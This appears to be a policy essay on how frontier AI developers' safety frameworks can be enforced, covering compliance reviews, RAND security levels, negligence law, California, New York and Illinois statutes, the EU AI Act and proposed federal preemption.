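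In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The public record does not establish that OpenAI broke its framework. Whether it did depends on what OpenAI meant by the text and on tests that OpenAI chose. OpenAI clarified the text only when it released the model, so outsiders could not contest the clarification beforehand.

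### Principles before rules

Lawmakers who don't want companies to decide such questions must choose how specific to make the law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles to rules. Principles state a goal, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while rules tell a company exactly what to do, such as run a given test by a given procedure. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and leave companies in less doubt, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve the goal.

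A pledge to secure model weights against theft could be written into law as a principle or as a rule. A principle might require developers to protect their weights against the thieves likely to want them. The company would choose its defences, and the regulator would decide whether they were good enough. A rule might require two named employees to approve every copy of the weights and the company to log each one. An inspector could check this quickly, but a company could comply fully and still lose the weights to a thief who got in another way.

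Even a precisely worded commitment can leave room to argue about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing models that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. By Gallagher's account, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and the company said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

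Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own capacity. The law would probably become more rule-based over time. Their case rests on several assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood, and many safety practices are new.
- Companies are best placed to improve those practices, but their interests differ from the public's.
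- Regulators have little expertise, yet they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they say, may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

They also apply their approach to nine safety practices and reach different conclusions about how specific each rule should be. A duty to have a responsible scaling policy should stay abstract for now, though it could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul. Reporting duties can be quite specific, because governments know fairly well what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security rules fall in between, because the study of attacks on AI systems is young, but national security experts know a great deal about keeping secrets from foreign spies that many people in the industry don't.

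The weak point is the regulator, which may need nearly as much knowledge to decide that a company's defences are inadequate as it would have needed to write the rule. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other American industries enforce security standards, gives some discouraging examples. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces the health-records privacy law lost 30% of its investigators and at one point had only 60, while reported breaches rose sharply. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants.

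The health law covers more than a million organisations, but only a small number of companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator with a small, expert staff could know each of them well. Without that staff, a company could decide for itself what a broad principle meant, much as happened with the Preparedness Framework in February.

### Outside reviews of compliance

A regulator can leave some of the checking to compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), a paper led by GovAI researchers, describes how voluntary reviews could work. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether the framework itself is good enough to separate "adequacy reviews".

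"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a review and handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand the technology but have never run compliance reviews. Pairing the two would fill most of these gaps, but it would make contracts more complicated and could cause some confusion over who is responsible for the result.

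To review the pledge on model weights, the reviewer would first turn it into controls, specific measures that are either in place or not. These might include a current list of everyone with access, recorded approval for each copy, and an alarm for unusually large transfers. The reviewer would then test a random selection of them against logs and interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of the whole exercise:

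| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and model-testing firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and technical tests |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short set of controls | A full set of controls |
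| Published | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give the public very little information. The reviewer would compare vague promises with formal documents, and the company could announce the review without disclosing the reviewer's findings.

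Even a thorough review involves a conflict of interest, because the company hires and pays the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may be too lenient with a large client they want to keep. This pressure could be stronger for small firms, since one AI company might supply much of their income. A reviewer that also sells model tests to the company has a further reason to please it, but the organisations that test models understand them best. Homewood and colleagues suggest using several reviewers and avoiding those that sell the company other services, and they note that auditors also have reputations to protect. These measures help, but the company still chooses its reviewers. A regulator could choose them instead and charge the company, though this would require a law.

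Experience in other fields suggests that an imperfect outside check is better than none. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, a routine safeguard. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. But in the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used for outside security checks missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

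### RAND's security levels and four options

Another way to make a vague pledge more specific is to tie it to a scale the company didn't write. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 covers their highest-priority operations. The report also recommends a preliminary set of defences for each level.

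A company can then replace "we will secure our weights" with "we will reach level 3 by June". A reviewer can check the company's defences against the list, and hired hackers can try to break in. The highest levels are harder to verify, because a small team's failure to break in is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service with more time would also fail.

Mitch and colleagues use these levels in the strictest of four options for governing AI security, which would set an adequacy standard. Congress would give an institute in the Department of Commerce power over developers, sorted into tiers by the computing power used in training. In their example, a developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to defend against foreign states, submit a security plan for approval and let government hackers test its systems. Detailed rules would set out the basic measures,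 while the harder goals, at roughly levels 3 and 4, would be outcomes that each company could reach in its own way. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day of delay, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. The institute could also halt training or release until the company fixed critical problems.

The other options are less strict. Under one, only developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would have to meet the standard. Under another, an industry consortium would certify its members and could expel those that fell short. Under the mildest, companies would regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence and helped to vet staff. Mitch and colleagues judge that the milder the option, the weaker security and compliance would be and the lighter the burden on industry. They don't recommend one, because they think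 the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI could become.

These ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues drew on seven existing schemes and 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI companies. They found too little public data to say which scheme had produced the best security.

The history of the US electricity industry, which the researchers recount, may be the nearest precedent for turning pledges into law. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, utilities set up a body to run voluntary reliability standards. Some utilities did not fully comply, and the body eventually asked Congress for help. It received the power to penalise offenders in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Industry continued to draft the standards, and the federal government approved and enforced them. The standards took forty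 years to become binding, and a later official review found that those on cybersecurity still left out some recognised good practice.

### Negligence and a company's own words

Courts can also enforce a pledge indirectly, after someone is harmed. To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Safety frameworks are mainly relevant to what counts as reasonable care.

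Other companies' practices are evidence of what counts as reasonable care. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons and one doesn't, the omission counts against it. But industry custom doesn't settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, though most of the industry had not adopted them. A company's own framework can also be evidence. If the framework requires a certain safeguard for a certain kind of model, and the company releases such a model without it, a plaintiff can argue that the company knew both the danger and the remedy. Courts usually treat such a document as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard itself.

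This encourages companies to promise more than a lone reckless rival would, but also to put less in writing. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back when the reviewer asks questions, because a review showing that the company knew of a possible harm and did nothing may help to establish negligence. A company could protect itself by hiring a law firm as its reviewer, since legal privilege can keep the findings confidential, but this would defeat much of the purpose of the review.

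Nobody yet knows how well liability or other legal tools would prevent an AI catastrophe. To identify the most promising ones, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar of RAND surveyed 24 American experts in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This method collects informed opinion, which is useful when there are no past cases to study, but it can't show that a law works.

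Other RAND researchers doubt that governments alone can manage the risks in time. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that businesses and civil society groups can sometimes make up for gaps in government action. They drew on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

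### When pledges bind, companies may promise less

Any method that holds a company to its own commitments is weaker if the company commits to less. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law just before it took effect in January 2026. By Gallagher's account, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, while Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which the law doesn't cover. The Midas Project is a critic of the industry, but the incentive it describes is real, since few corporate lawyers would advise a client to volunteer for duties that carry fines.

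A compliance reviewer would be little help here. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass a review because the document is easy to comply with. Homewood and colleagues identified part of this problem in 2025, warning that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking. They urged companies to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, but a company that expects an inspection has good reason to prefer optional ones.

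Someone therefore has to judge the content of a framework as well. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. They suggest one possible formula that multiplies scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that high scores on two of them can't make up for a very low score on the third. They want governments to do the grading, with advice from academics and civil society, because companies should not "grade their own homework". Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them, so they wrote 65 narrower ones. Neither set of grades has legal force. A legislature that required a minimum grade would create an adequacy standard, and the arguments over principles and rules would then apply to the rubric.

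Neither GovAI nor RAND has a single position on enforcement, and a RAND researcher co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. But GovAI researchers mostly start with a document that a company has written and ask who should check or grade it. Mitch and colleagues start with an outside standard and ask how to make companies meet it, which gives companies much less room for evasive wording.

Their approach suits security, where governments have decades of experience. It would be harder to apply to the question of how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Schuett and colleagues found wide disagreement among experts in 2024 about which safeguards matched which dangerous abilities, and the companies held most of the relevant knowledge. A regulator would still have to start with what the companies disclosed on that question.

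## What the laws have made binding, and where researchers still disagree

By July 2026, three American states had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin in January 2028. None of the three sets a standard for whether a framework is adequate or requires developers to have a license. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting such a standard, though in very general terms.

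### California's template

California's SB 53 grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also commissioned an expert report, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to that report. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It too covers only very large models, so his objection to SB 1047 can't fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 53 also requires much less of companies, and the industry had fought SB 1047 hard.

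The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a short report with each new model, covering such matters as its release date and intended uses. Developers in this group that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, theft of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't specify what the approach should be, and an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

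It is hard to tell how many models cross the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used outside estimates to count three as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the California law, although none of its models is on that list, and the law also counts the computing power used to train a finished model further.

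Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights would count only after it had led to death, injury or some larger catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

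Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. They also dropped a provision under which the attorney general would have warned them about dangerous smaller developers. However, they broadened the definition of a catastrophe, which had required 100 deaths and now covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

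### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's in June 2025. An early version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models in the state, which would have amounted to an adequacy standard. It also included outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, but all three provisions were later dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes lowered penalties and replaced a test based on computing costs with a $500 million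 revenue test.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's wording but is stricter on reporting, with a limit of 72 hours for most incidents. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and gives the department broad power to make rules. That power may prove to be the most important part of the act, because officials could make the framework duty more precise without going back to the legislature.

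New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, so the requirement works more like the registry that Toner and Fist had thought governments were ready to build than like licensing.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its yearly independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier models and may see unredacted documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.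 The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit requirement stayed in the Illinois bill after negotiations with Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and protected companies' proprietary information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act.

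| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
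| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European approach

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers dangerous. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026. The Act also covers a broader range of risks, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

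The act contains little detail on how to meet these duties. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. In the terms Schuett and colleagues use, the act sets principles and the code is closer to rules. Signatories commit to publishing a safety framework, at least in summary, and to having outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they can't find suitable experts. Companies said that even with these exceptions, the evaluation commitment went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, argued that companies should not be left to assess themselves.

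### Why the laws resemble each other

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. Nearly all also include security measures, though Anthropic's proposal does not.

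A company wrote one of the nine, and two others depend on companies' signatures, so part of this agreement reflects the industry's own views. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, who wrote the comparison, attribute the rest mostly to the same few companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU code.

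They also found that bills close to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Only three of the six state bills had passed, which is a small sample, but the changes within each bill follow the same pattern. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost provisions that companies opposed, and their final versions required little beyond what the leading developers already said they did. This fits Karnofsky's conclusion that legislators find it easiest to require what companies already do.

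### When a company deletes its promise to pause

Suppose a company's framework promises to pause training if a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready, and the company then deletes that promise.

Under a bare publication duty, a regulator could make the company post the new version and nothing more.

The three state laws also require the company to keep its promise for as long as the promise remains in its framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had trained past its own limit before removing the promise, but not if it did so afterward. The company has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. California's law gives no official the power to reject the new framework and doesn't specify which version binds the company during those 30 days. The attorney general could still act if the justification was materially misleading, unless the company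 had made it reasonably and in good faith. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would also check whether the company had followed the old text and announced the new one on time.

An adequacy standard would let a regulator judge whether the safeguards left after the deletion were good enough. If they weren't, the company would have to restore the pause or find another way to reduce the danger. The EU act moves toward such a standard, because a company's duty to reduce serious risks still applies after it edits a document. But the duty is so broadly worded that the company could argue at length that its other measures were enough.

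Under licensing, a developer's promise to pause would hardly matter, because the regulator could make the pause a condition of the licence or refuse permission to train or release the next model.

Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). But the company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under state law. If only that document counts, California's adherence duty never covered the pause commitment. The state could argue that the RSP also qualifies, because the statute defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't settle the question. Its ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

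### Whether a company's own text is enough

The case for starting with transparency is that governments lack information. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, a problem that compulsory disclosure addresses directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Newsom commissioned, also described transparency as a way to advance safety research. If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a standard written now could require the wrong ones.

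From January 2027, SB 53 also requires California to publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions. These recommendations concern which models and developers the law should cover, but no official has to report on whether the companies' safeguards are adequate.

Caroli and Mehta use Anthropic's Mythos model to illustrate what that leaves open. In April 2026 the company restricted access to a small set of vetted organisations because the model could find security flaws in software. No authority could have compelled Anthropic to do this, and another developer might have released the model to everyone. They conclude that only binding law can guarantee such restraint. However, the restriction is also an example of a voluntary system working, and one careful decision is little evidence of how other companies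 will act or how later models will be handled. Caroli and Mehta add that legal mandates would not be enough by themselves, since skilled attackers can often get around companies' existing safeguards.

Starting with transparency makes most sense if legislators come back later and ask for more. So far the evidence that they will is weak. Caroli and Mehta suggest that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it and lost their stronger provisions. States can still add to the template, as Illinois did with a better check on whether companies follow their frameworks, but companies there still decide what the frameworks contain. The laws are very new, though, and a serious incident or a few years of embarrassing audit reports could change what legislators are willing to demand.

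### Who checks

The Illinois law, as enacted, requires the auditor to report on whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. It does not require the auditor to test a model, although CSIS describes it as requiring third-party evaluation of models. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the audit is a compliance review rather than an adequacy review.

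The rules on fees and financial interests remove only the most blatant conflicts that Homewood and colleagues described, since the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Caroli and Mehta worry instead that duties and penalties for evaluators would discourage the small, independent groups that do much of this work. The Illinois law penalizes only the developer for a missing audit or a breach of a safety framework, so their concern about penalties looks less serious there.

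The federal government has concentrated on testing the models themselves, and only with the companies' agreement. After Mythos, the White House briefly considered requiring a review of models before release, but the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme instead. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order cut the government's early access to certain models to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected compulsory licensing. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

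Government testers can look for dangers that a compliance auditor would never see, but a company can refuse them access. The Illinois auditor has a legal right to the documents but no duty to examine the model. Neither arrangement gives anyone outside the company both the right to test a model and the power to stop its release.

Members of Congress have proposed combining private checks with public oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with colleagues in July 2026, would rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a yearly report to Congress on whether these bodies are really independent of the AI industry. Congress would still have to act on any problems the report revealed.

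### Whether federal law should override the states

Preemption, when federal law displaces state law, has been the most contested part of every recent federal proposal. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker defended his state's approach when he signed SB 315, saying that Congress and the president were unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests".

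On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created national rules for frontier developers and blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the block. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, gave two other California laws as examples of what the draft would displace, one on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the wording could also displace three state laws on frontier developers. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

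LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It also argued that what it called the Fable incident proved the country needed a transparent and lawful way to handle national security risks from AI. The government had no statute written for that purpose, so on June 12 it used an export control directive, a tool designed for something else, to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

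The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would give federal officials considerably more power than any of the three states has. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe were imminent. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that would grow with the size of the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, judged the bill better than the June draft but objected that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

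The three state laws on frontier models are similar, which weakens the case for preempting them on the grounds that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. They use the same thresholds of computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophe and nearly the same list of topics for a framework. A company that prepared for the Illinois audit and reported every incident within 72 hours would have done most of what the other two states require. All three laws also let developers meet a suitable federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own, though Illinois allows this only if the federal rules include an equivalent independent audit.

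A better argument for a federal law is that only the federal government has the security expertise and reach to deal with the most dangerous models. But Congress could give it that role and leave the state laws in place. If Congress displaces them, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how strong the federal duties are. Replacing the state laws with something like the FRONTIER Act would probably make enforcement tougher immediately. It would also prevent states from trying stronger rules like Illinois's audit requirement, and only states have made safety frameworks binding in the United States so far.
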